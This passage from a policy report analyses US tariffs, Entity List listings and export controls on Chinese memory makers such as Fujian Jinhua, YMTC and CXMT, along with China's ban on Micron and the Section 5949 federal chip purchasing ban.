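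The $100 is a small push, only 1 percent of the server's price, and wages, shipping and the location of suppliers can easily matter more. The duty on a finished Chinese server is 25 times as large and probably did much more to move server assembly, but it moved assembly out of China, not out of the United States.

Importers may now owe other duties too. In July 2026 the Trade Representative added tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies that it believes do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour (Covington, *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration*, 2026). These tariffs have exemptions, and some semiconductors also face Section 232 tariffs.

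### Who paid the tariffs

Economists can use customs data to test President Trump's frequent claim that China was paying the tariffs. The data record the monthly quantity and pre-duty value of each product from each country, which gives an average price before duty. Suppose a Chinese part sells for $100 and the United States puts a 25 percent tariff on it. If the exporter cuts the price to $80, the duty is $20 and the American importer still pays $100, so the exporter bears the whole cost. If the exporter keeps charging $100, the importer pays $125, which economists call full pass-through.

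*The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) compared price changes for products that faced new tariffs with those for products that did not. Foreign exporters barely lowered their prices, so American buyers paid almost the entire tariff. By the end of 2018, the tariffs were reducing American real income by $1.4 billion a month, on top of what importers paid the Treasury. Most of this loss came from buyers switching to more expensive sources or doing without.

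*The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum and colleagues, 2020) also found full pass-through. It used the results in a model of the whole American economy, in which American companies and consumers who bought imports lost $51 billion a year, or 0.27 percent of GDP. Tariff revenue and gains to protected American producers offset most of that, so the tariffs mostly moved money from some Americans to others, with a net loss of about $7 billion.

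The U.S. International Trade Commission repeated the analysis with data up to March 2022 and also found that import prices rose about one for one with the tariff. Each percentage point of tariff reduced imports of the affected Chinese products by about 2 percent, and the effect grew as importers found new suppliers. Many importers testified that they had accepted lower profits, so the increase was not necessarily passed on to shoppers.

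These results are averages over thousands of products. For ten industries, including semiconductors and other electronic components, the commission also built a model to estimate what would have happened in each year without the tariffs. These are its results for electronic components in 2021:

| | Estimated effect of the tariffs |
|---|---|
| Price of imports from China, with duty | +25.0% |
| Price of American-made components | +3.1% |
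| Average price in the United States | +4.1% |
| Value of imports from China, with duty | −72.3% |
| Value of imports from other countries | +32.2% |
| Value of American output | +6.4% |

None of the other nine industries lost as large a share of its Chinese imports. The trade data are consistent with this, as imports of Chinese components fell from $24.3 billion in 2018 to $8.9 billion in 2019 and stayed there. By a rough calculation from the estimates and the actual figures for 2021, American output was about $8 billion higher than it would have been without the tariffs, and imports from other countries were about $21 billion higher. About half of the gain in American output came from higher prices, so the tariffs raised the quantity produced by only about 3 percent.

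These numbers are only a loose guide to chips, because the category has 234 product codes and includes solar cells and assembled circuit boards. The Semiconductor Industry Association used a much narrower group of products, whose imports from China fell 40 percent, from $2.5 billion in 2017 to $1.5 billion in 2020. The 25 percent price increase is also closer to an assumption than a finding, because the model applied full pass-through, taken from the earlier analysis, to every industry.

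The raw price data for components are too erratic to show how much of the tariff Chinese exporters absorbed. The average price of Chinese components before duty more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by almost half in 2019. The fall could mean that exporters absorbed much of the tariff after all. But an average price also falls when buyers stop importing the most expensive items, which is a likely explanation in a category this broad.

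The estimates also leave out the effect on companies that buy components. If chips cost 4 percent more, a server or car manufacturer has higher costs and may produce less, but the model does not subtract that loss from the gain in component output. It also excludes any security benefit from buying less from China.

Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, blames American trade policy for another problem, the chip shortage that began in 2020. Bown argues that the 2018 trade and technology conflict with China had disrupted the industry and put the supply of chips at risk before the pandemic. This is difficult to test because during the pandemic demand for computers jumped, and carmakers cancelled chip orders and then wanted them back. The tariffs alone probably explain little of the shortage, since it affected Europe and Japan too, but export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to hoard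 chips.

### Trade through third countries

Replacing a Chinese factory with a Vietnamese one reduces US dependence on China, but if the Vietnamese factory only adds a casing to Chinese parts, the dependence remains and is harder to see. Later research suggests that much of the new trade fell between these two cases.

Alfaro and Chor (2023), in *Global Supply Chains*, found that Vietnam and Mexico gained much of the American market that China lost, and that the prices of their goods rose as they did so. Both countries also received more Chinese investment or goods. Freund, Mattoo and colleagues (2024), in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*, examined imports product by product and found that the countries that replaced China tended to be those already closely tied to Chinese supply chains. These countries' own imports from China also grew faster than other countries' did,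 especially in strategic industries.

This does not prove that exporters simply relabeled Chinese goods and sent them through Vietnam. In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha and colleagues (2024) looked for goods that entered Vietnam from China and left for the United States under the same product code. This pattern appeared common in data for the whole country, but they found far less of it when they followed individual companies, because often one Vietnamese company imported the product while an unrelated one made it for export.

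A chip is harder to disguise in this way than a piece of furniture, because its country of origin is normally where the wafer factory is. It is easier, and legal, to build the Chinese chip into a larger product, as in the server example. Trade statistics then count the chip as part of a Taiwanese or Mexican product, so they don't show how much Chinese memory Americans were still buying.

### Fujian Jinhua

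Fujian Jinhua was a state-owned company building a large DRAM factory in Jinjiang, on China's south-eastern coast. It had no memory technology of its own. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, was developing the manufacturing process for it and had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese operations.

Micron sued both companies in California in December 2017, claiming that those engineers had taken its DRAM secrets with them. UMC and Jinhua sued Micron in China for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a court in Fujian, Jinhua's home province, ordered Micron to stop selling some of its products there. WorldECR (2018), a trade publication on export controls, described the order as the Chinese government blocking Micron's sales.

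The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence for supplying Jinhua with any item under US jurisdiction, and stated that applications would be refused by default. The listing procedure was much simpler than a Section 301 case, as it needs no hearing or public comment. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

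The official reason, given in the Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), was that Jinhua was about to add a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with technology of American origin. The department said this would threaten the "long term economic viability" of the American companies that supply memory for military systems. It did not claim that Jinhua's chips would go into Chinese weapons. In practice, the American companies meant Micron, so the department was using an export control to protect one company from a future competitor.

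American equipment makers stopped deliveries within days and withdrew the engineers who were installing their machines. UMC suspended its work on the DRAM process. Three California companies sold more than 40 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Jinhua had no adequate substitute for their machines at some production steps. A half-finished factory also needs the manufacturers' engineers to install the machines and get them working together. In early 2019 Jinhua halted its plans to produce DRAM.

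The export control disrupted production at Jinhua's factory, which kept its chips out of every market, including China's. A tariff could not have done this, because Jinhua had not yet sold chips to Americans and China alone was buying more than half of the world's semiconductors. Even a 100 percent American tariff would have left Jinhua free to sell to Chinese phone and computer makers, gain experience and reduce its costs.

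On 1 November 2018 the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Jinhua, UMC and several engineers. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. She found that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Micron and Jinhua had settled their own lawsuits two months before the acquittal.

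Critics can fairly object that the United States wrecked a company's business more than five years before a court found it not guilty. The Commerce Department would answer that the Entity List is meant to prevent harm, not punish a crime, so a listing requires much less proof than a conviction. UMC's guilty plea also shows that someone stole Micron's secrets, even though prosecutors could not prove Jinhua's part in it. But the department based the listing on "likely" American technology and harm to a domestic supplier, grounds that could have applied to almost any new Chinese memory maker.

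Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because it depended on a foreign partner for its manufacturing process and had not finished its factory. China still entered the DRAM market through CXMT, which began production in Hefei in 2019 after buying patents once owned by Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. CXMT was not on the Entity List, and for the next three years it could buy most of the American machines it wanted.

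## From 2022: export controls on Chinese memory makers

In October 2022 BIS restricted the supply of American machines, parts and services to every plant in China that made memory beyond a set level of technology. It added YMTC to the Entity List that December, and in December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. YMTC and CXMT have both grown a great deal since then, almost entirely in ordinary memory, and are furthest behind in HBM.

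### How equipment limits what a memory maker can sell

A memory maker's output depends on how many wafers its machines can process and how much memory fits on each wafer. In early 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, examined one of CXMT's first DDR5 chips. DDR5 is the current standard for DRAM in PCs and servers. The chip stored 16 gigabits in 67 square millimetres, or 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres holds roughly 2,100 gigabytes, ignoring defects and the wasted edge.

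If a competitor with newer machines fits 50% more memory into the same area, each of its wafers holds almost 3,200 gigabytes. CXMT then has to process three wafers to match two of the competitor's. It needs more machines, chemicals and factory space to make the same amount of memory, so its costs are higher.

Equipment controls can therefore limit how much a company makes and raise the price it needs to make a profit. High costs matter more in a slump and less when memory is scarce, as in 2026, or when the state covers the losses. For some products, such as HBM, a company without the right machines may have very little to sell at any price.

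### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set one threshold for each kind of memory:

- For NAND flash, the controls cover plants that make chips with 128 or more layers. Flash makers stack memory cells on top of each other, like the floors of a building, to store more in the same area.
- For DRAM, they cover plants that make chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The half-pitch is half the distance between one line in the memory array and the next.

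These thresholds were close to what Chinese companies could already do. YMTC was selling 128-layer flash and had a 232-layer chip almost ready. CXMT was making 19-nanometre DRAM and working on a 17-nanometre version.

The main restriction is in section 744.23 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a simple spare part, if it knows or has good reason to know that a plant in China makes chips beyond a threshold and will use the item to develop or make chips. A supplier that doesn't know what the plant makes still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

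Section 744.23 applies to individual plants, not whole companies, so a Chinese company can still buy many American machines for a plant that makes only older chips. Each building counts as a separate plant, so a company could order machines for an older line and use them on an advanced line next door. In 2024 BIS warned suppliers to treat physically connected buildings as a sign of such diversion.

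Section 744.6 separately restricts "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents. They need a licence to help an advanced Chinese plant, even with equipment that is otherwise outside US jurisdiction. Help includes shipping a machine, arranging its shipment and servicing it. The rule could stop an American engineer at a foreign company from repairing a foreign machine, but a year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries.

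BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned plants but judges applications for American and allied-owned plants in China case by case. It first gave the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix a one-year authorisation to supply their Chinese plants, then an indefinite one. At the end of 2025 it replaced the indefinite authorisations with annual licences.

BIS's official reasons were more military than in the Jinhua case, and it did not mention protecting Micron. It argued that advanced memory helps to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard for a supplier to tell civilian customers from military ones.

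### Apple and the listing of YMTC

In 2022, YMTC was close to winning Apple as a customer. Nikkei Asia reported in October that Apple had spent months certifying YMTC's 128-layer flash for the iPhone. Apple planned to use it first in phones for the Chinese market, and had considered eventually buying as much as 40 percent of its iPhone flash from YMTC. YMTC's chips cost at least a fifth less than its competitors'.

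American senators from both parties objected to Apple's plan. On the day it issued the October rules, BIS put YMTC on the Unverified List, which names companies when BIS has been unable to check how they use American goods. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from YMTC's plant within days. Apple then put its plan on hold, according to Nikkei.

No law prevented Apple from buying YMTC's chips. Political pressure was probably the main reason it stopped, but the export controls also made YMTC a riskier supplier. A phone maker needs tens of millions of identical chips on schedule, and YMTC could no longer be sure of getting spare parts, repairs or new machines.

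The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved YMTC to the Entity List on 16 December because of a risk that it would pass American goods to Huawei and Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, according to the bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022). Lawmakers had pressed for a listing for months and accused YMTC of illegally diverting goods to Huawei, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Chinese, Russian Entities to Entity List, Including YMTC* (2022). BIS needed to find only a significant risk, and it published no evidence of an actual diversion.

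The October rules already covered YMTC's most advanced production. The listing extended the licence requirement to everything the company might buy from the United States, including items for research and older products. It also extended the requirement to YMTC's Japanese subsidiary. On the same day, BIS listed 21 companies and institutes in China's AI chip industry, as Alper (2022) reported in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*.

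By 2026 YMTC had become one of the world's largest flash makers, though it had earlier looked as if it might follow Jinhua. TrendForce predicted that it could leave the market for advanced flash by 2024, and in early 2023 Chinese media reported that it was laying off about a tenth of its staff. But YMTC had a working factory and its own chip design, which Jinhua never had, and state-backed investors gave it about $7 billion in new capital.

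### China's ban on Micron

China responded in May 2023. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious potential network security issues" and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It gave no technical details.

The security case for the ban was weak, at least in public. Tim Culpan, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, pointed out that an attacker would more likely target a processor or a networking chip. The same objection applies to American claims that Chinese memory could be used to spy on its users. Culpan also called the ban almost meaningless commercially. Micron got only 11 percent of its revenue, about $3.3 billion, from China, and most of the chips it sold there left the country inside computers and phones.

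That estimate was too optimistic. A month later, Micron said that companies headquartered in China accounted for about a quarter of its revenue and that roughly half of this was at risk. Its estimate was higher because many Chinese companies buy its chips through offices and distributors outside China. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered. Micron would still sell to Chinese carmakers and phone makers, and to Chinese companies with large data centres abroad.

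The loss is hard to measure. Micron's total revenue fell by about half in the financial year ending in August 2023, but memory prices had collapsed everywhere. Micron then found other customers for almost everything it could make because of the AI boom.

Culpan expected South Korean or Japanese companies to take over Micron's Chinese sales, since memory chips are largely interchangeable. The US government feared this too and, according to the Financial Times, had asked South Korea's government to discourage Samsung and SK hynix from filling the gap. CXMT and YMTC could not have replaced Micron in most servers in 2023; CXMT, for example, was not yet selling DDR5. By 2025, Reuters had named Samsung, SK hynix, CXMT and YMTC as beneficiaries of the ban. The ban shielded Chinese suppliers from Micron's competition for some customers just as their products were becoming good enough for those customers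 to buy.

### The 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea and put it beside their own AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended most of these sales. BIS noted that China's own AI processors relied on imported HBM.

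The control covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the memory's bandwidth (how much data it can transfer in a second) divided by the area of the stack or its package.

HBM3, the memory in most versions of Nvidia's H100 processor, has 1,024 data connections per stack, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second. At eight bits to a byte, a stack's bandwidth is 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes a second. A stack measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 6.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than three times the threshold.

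The same calculation for other memory, using typical speeds and approximate areas, shows how the threshold separates HBM from everything else:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Area (mm²) | Density | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 | Yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Yes |
| HBM2 stack (2016) | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes |
| GDDR6 graphics memory chip | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | No |
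| DDR5 chip | 12.8 | about 100 | 0.1 | No |

BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It based the limit on bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that buyers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

The control also covers HBM made in South Korea, because all three HBM makers use American machines. BIS calls this kind of control on foreign-made goods a foreign direct product rule. By default, BIS refuses licences to Chinese-owned companies and approves them for others. An exception lets certain American and allied-owned companies in the restricted countries receive some HBM without a licence, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

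This control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. The rules for the finished processor apply instead, so HBM can still reach China inside any processor that the US government allows Nvidia or AMD to sell there.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in preparation for US restrictions, and that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. BIS published the rule on 2 December but did not require compliance with the HBM control until 31 December, so suppliers had four more weeks to ship. Stockpiling delayed the control's effect on Huawei's output of AI processors.

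### New limits on equipment

The December 2024 package also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The 140 included many Chinese equipment makers but not CXMT.

BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology or components. It therefore claimed jurisdiction over a wide range of foreign-made machines bound for 16 of the listed organisations. For example, an etching machine built in Malaysia for one of these 16 would contain computer chips. BIS presumes that the factory that made those chips used at least one American tool, and one such chip is enough to bring the whole machine under US law.

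Most of these controls do not apply to shipments by Japanese companies from Japan or Dutch companies from the Netherlands. Both governments had introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, and BIS left much of the regulation of these shipments to them. The gap is important because Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Netherlands' ASML are among the world's largest equipment makers. They continued to service machines or sell important inputs in China, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

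BIS also replaced the 18-nanometre half-pitch test for DRAM, because manufacturers could increase memory density without reducing the half-pitch. The new test covered chips with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, or with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres. BIS said it did not intend to change which plants the controls then affected.

The density limit in the December rule seems to have been a mistake. CXMT's DDR5 chip, which TechInsights classed as a 16-nanometre product, has a density of 0.239, below that limit, although the old test would have covered it. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lowered the limit to 0.20, which does cover the chip. It also added a limit on the number of vertical connections through each chip, which is aimed at HBM.

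China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting exports of graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Chipmakers and defence companies use all these materials. In November 2025 Beijing suspended the ban for a year as part of a trade truce.

### Equipment stockpiles and Chinese tools

Chinese chipmakers bought far more equipment after the controls than before. These figures come from SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association:

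| Year | Equipment sales in China | Equipment sales worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | $107.6 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | $106.3 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $117.1 billion | 42% |

Some of this was stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules. Under the December 2024 rule, if a supplier has already shipped a stockpiled machine to a warehouse in China, moving it later to the plant it was originally intended for is not a new transfer, so it needs no new licence under the rules for foreign-made equipment.

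But the figures don't show how much of the equipment companies used and how much they stored. They also include machines for mature-node chips, which remained mostly legal to sell to China, and purchases by foreign-owned plants in China. They do at least show that the controls did not stop China's chip industry as a whole from expanding.

Chinese equipment makers grew quickly too. Sales at Naura, the largest, doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion yuan ($4 billion) in 2024. YMTC became one of the most important customers for Chinese tools because it had lost access to American ones. Trade-press reports in mid-2025 put the Chinese share of YMTC's equipment at about 45 percent, compared with 15 to 27 percent at other large Chinese chipmakers, and described plans for a trial line with only Chinese tools. The reports gave no method for calculating these shares. A share based on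 the number of machines, for example, would overstate China's progress if the most difficult steps still depended on foreign machines.

### The cost to American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere, examines what happens to American companies when the US government restricts their Chinese customers. It uses a database of supplier relationships to identify the affected companies, then compares each company's share price with the price predicted from wider market movements.

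Affected suppliers' shares did about 2.5 percent worse than predicted in the weeks after an announcement, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Bank lending to these suppliers, their profits and their employment also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including unrestricted ones. The study found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

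The study covers export controls on all kinds of Chinese companies, and a falling share price measures the losses investors expect. Actual losses can differ, as they did at first for memory equipment. Lam Research, a California company whose etching machines are especially important for making flash memory, warned in October 2022 that the new rules would reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Its sales to China fell to about $4.5 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2023, but rose the following year to about $6.3 billion, or 42 percent of its revenue, higher than before the controls.

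Lam might have sold even more without the controls. Chinese companies also made some of these purchases earlier than they otherwise would have, and Lam could lose years of orders for parts and service each time a Chinese machine replaces one of its own. The long-term loss to American equipment makers may therefore be larger than their recent accounts show, but nobody can measure it yet.

### Did the controls slow Chinese memory or speed it up?

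The best evidence that the controls slowed Chinese companies is in HBM. SK hynix began producing HBM3E in volume in March 2024, but CXMT was making only small quantities in the autumn of 2026, with a reported yield of 20 to 30 percent.

A low yield is hard to fix because one bad layer ruins a stack. If a stack has eight layers and each has an 84 percent chance of working, only about 25 percent of stacks work (0.84⁸). Raising the chance to 97 percent per layer would raise the yield to 78 percent. Precise machines for drilling, bonding and testing make this improvement easier, but CXMT has had trouble getting them. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, summarised a South Korean report that CXMT was exploring a different design, three-dimensional DRAM, partly for this reason. Nobody knows yet whether that design can match HBM for running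 AI models.

Still, CXMT would have been behind without any controls. It began making DRAM only in 2019. Even Samsung, which had decades of experience and could buy any equipment it wanted, struggled to get its HBM3E approved by Nvidia. The controls probably lengthened CXMT's delay, but the evidence does not show by how much.

The effect is much harder to see in ordinary DRAM. CXMT's DDR5 reached shops around the end of 2024, about four years after SK hynix launched the first DDR5 products. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue then almost doubled in a year. The company could still buy many foreign machines while it expanded, so its growth is better evidence of the limits of the controls than of Chinese self-sufficiency.

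The argument that the controls hastened self-sufficiency rests mainly on YMTC and the equipment makers. Before the controls, Chinese factory managers had little reason to risk a production line on an untested local machine when they could buy a proven American one. The controls removed that option and gave Naura and its competitors demanding customers willing to help them find faults, which is what new equipment makers most need.

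Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, though. It set up its main national chip fund in 2014, and BIS describes decades of effort to build an "independent and controllable" industry. Some of CXMT's progress may also have come from leaked technology. South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung employees of leaking the company's technology to CXMT, according to *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

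The controls seem to have sped up China's equipment industry more than its memory industry. YMTC would probably have grown faster with Apple as a customer and American machines in its plants. But it now depends less on American suppliers, so Washington would gain less by restricting it again.

### CXMT and Hua Hong in 2026

CXMT appears to have stayed off the Entity List. In mid-2026, CSIS described CXMT as subject to section 744.23 and YMTC as listed. Wang (2026) reported in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that CXMT is challenging its place on the 1260H list in court.

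Section 744.23 already covers CXMT's plants that make advanced DRAM, but an Entity List entry would normally extend the licence requirement to its older plants, its offices and any research outside the advanced plants. If BIS gave CXMT the same treatment as the 16 organisations it singled out in 2024, many more foreign-made machines would also need a licence. Japanese and Dutch suppliers could probably keep selling to CXMT unless their own governments stopped them.

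Under section 744.23 of its export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell a supplier directly that sales to a particular customer need a licence. This is quicker than publishing a rule, and BIS doesn't have to name the customer in public.

It used such letters in April 2026 against Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. It ordered Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the three biggest American equipment makers, to stop supplying several plants owned by Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali, according to FDD, which drew on Reuters reporting. Hua Hong mainly makes mature-node chips, but Reuters had reported in March that the company had developed the capacity to make 7-nanometre chips. Hua Hong was also reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's production of AI processors for Huawei. Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was on the Entity List.

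These letters take effect at once, so customers have little time to stockpile. But they bind only the companies that receive them, and a competitor without a letter may be able to take the order. FDD therefore called for pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own controls, and for the United States to claim jurisdiction over Japanese and Dutch machines if those countries refused.

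China objected in June when the US Commerce Department moved to close what the department called loopholes in its chip controls. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that American "abuse" of export controls was disrupting the world's semiconductor supply chains, according to *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (Xinhua, 2026). Pressure in Washington has since extended from CXMT's purchases to its sales. In November, Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called for a ban on CXMT in the American market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026). Adding CXMT to the Entity List would not ban its sales there, because a listing restricts only sales to CXMT.

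## From 2022: the federal purchasing ban and the tariff inquiry into mature-node chips

On 23 December 2022, a week after BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, President Biden signed the 2023 defence act. Section 5949 of the act bars federal agencies from buying chips made by YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, starting on 23 December 2027. Because SMIC makes cheap supporting chips for other companies, the ban reaches well beyond memory. In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 inquiry into Chinese chips, mainly because of worries about mature-node production. The inquiry ended a year later with a finding against China and a new tariff, which was set at zero percent.

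### What Section 5949 forbids

The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, contains two prohibitions. Agencies may not buy electronic parts, products or services that include a covered chip. For critical systems, they also may not buy electronics that use another product containing a covered chip. For example, an agency could not buy a drone's control station for a critical system if the drone contains a covered chip, even if the station itself contains none.

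The ban covers chips designed, produced or provided by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or their affiliates. The Pentagon or the Commerce Department can add any other company it finds to be owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That wording is broad enough to cover much of China's chip industry.

Critical systems are mainly those for intelligence, military command and weapons. An interagency council and the Pentagon can each add more. Ordinary payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems don't count.

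Section 5949 doesn't require agencies to remove covered chips from equipment they already own, or the FCC to add the chips to its Covered List. The ban is also narrower than the 2018 ban on Huawei and other Chinese telecoms equipment, which, as Mayer Brown (2022) explained, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the equipment as an important part of any system. Section 5949 appears to let contractors keep using covered chips outside critical systems. The Pentagon faces further purchasing limits under Section 805 of a later defence act.

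An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time, but only if they find that no compliant product is available when needed at a price that isn't prohibitive, and that the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. The defence secretary, the intelligence director and three other cabinet secretaries can also grant waivers on national security grounds, without a price test.

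### The proposed purchasing rule

Congress told the FAR Council, which writes the common procurement rules, to issue regulations by December 2025. The council missed that deadline and published a proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), in February 2026. It took comments until 20 April and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The ban starts in December 2027 even if the rule isn't final, but contractors can't be sure what they will have to certify until it is.

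Under the proposal, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products before bidding. If it could not tell who made the chips, it would have to ask its direct suppliers to investigate and certify the answer. Those suppliers would ask their own suppliers, and so on down the supply chain. The bidder would then certify that its products comply, or disclose the covered chips so that the agency could consider an exception or a waiver.

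A contractor that later found or suspected a covered chip would have 72 hours to report it. The statute allows up to 60 days and requires such reports only for critical systems. The council chose the shorter period and extended the duty to all electronics so that agencies would learn of possible security risks quickly.

The council was less strict about proof. It considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, but decided that too few electronics companies use them and that the cost would be high. Companies would not need outside audits either, and could rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate. An error early in the supply chain could therefore pass through several companies without any of them acting dishonestly.

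The rule would apply even to very small purchases. The council estimated that it would cost $1.9 billion over ten years, and that businesses would bear nearly all of this. It assumed that each of 45,900 prime contractors would spend about 12 hours making the inquiry, and each of 229,500 suppliers 4 hours. Redesigning a product to remove a covered chip would cost $150,000 to $500,000.

American chip designers that use SMIC and sell to the government, directly or as subcontractors, would also have to tell their private customers about covered chips in the products concerned. Buying CXMT or YMTC memory doesn't create this duty, because Congress tied it to purchases from SMIC and any companies that officials add later.

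### What a cloud provider could still buy

The proposed rule covers commercial IT services. If a cloud company rents computing power to one federal agency and thousands of private customers, the rule would apply to the servers it uses for the agency, even though the agency never owns them.

| Equipment | Used for | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with CXMT memory, bought in November 2027 | The agency | Yes | The company acquired it before the ban began |
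| Server with CXMT memory, bought in February 2028 | The agency | No, without a waiver or exception | It contains chips from a named company |
| Server with Samsung memory and a fan controller made by SMIC, bought in February 2028 | The agency | No, without a waiver or exception | One covered chip is enough |
| Server with CXMT memory, bought in February 2028 | Private customers only | Yes | The ban covers only what the government buys |
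| Payroll computer with YMTC flash, bought in February 2028 | The company's own staff | Yes | Payroll is incidental to the contract |

The main exception covers commercial products with no alternative source, and it lasts until 23 December 2028. It might allow the server with the SMIC fan controller if no other company made a suitable part. It would be harder to use for CXMT's memory, because three larger companies make similar products. For the first server in the table, the company would also have to disclose the CXMT memory in its bid or report it on discovery.

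The ban's effect on private buying depends on how a company runs its data centres. Amazon and Microsoft already keep separate cloud regions for government customers, so they could buy compliant servers for those regions and use CXMT memory in the rest. A smaller provider that runs every customer's work on the same machines would have to keep covered chips out of all of them or give up federal contracts. Many server manufacturers would probably rather sell one compliant model than track two versions of every board, and private customers would then also get servers without the covered chips.

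### How many American products contain Chinese chips

To comply with the ban, companies must be able to find out where their chips come from. In a 2024 BIS survey of American companies that use mature-node chips, more than two-thirds of the products contained chips from Chinese foundries, and nearly half of the companies could not tell whether theirs did. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called the results "fairly alarming".

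Those results are compatible with a small Chinese market share, because a product with many chips has many chances to include a Chinese one. If 1 percent of all chips came from Chinese foundries, a product with 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one Chinese chip. BIS also found that Chinese foundries supplied only a few percent of the chips in the products, by both number and value.

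So the survey is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of heavy dependence. A count of products doesn't show whether a company could easily replace its one Chinese voltage regulator or whether the whole board depends on it.

The survey makes the FAR Council's cost estimate look optimistic, because the council assumed that only 5 percent of prime contractors would find covered chips in what they sell. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the survey covered all Chinese foundries and Section 5949 names only SMIC, but SMIC is the largest. It is also hard to believe that a supplier could trace its chips in four hours when so many companies had failed to do so for the survey.

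### Is there too much mature-node capacity?

The case for a tariff rests more on the claim that China is subsidising too many chip factories than on the risk of hidden functions in chips. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, is among those who have warned that subsidised Chinese production could hurt foreign makers of older chips.

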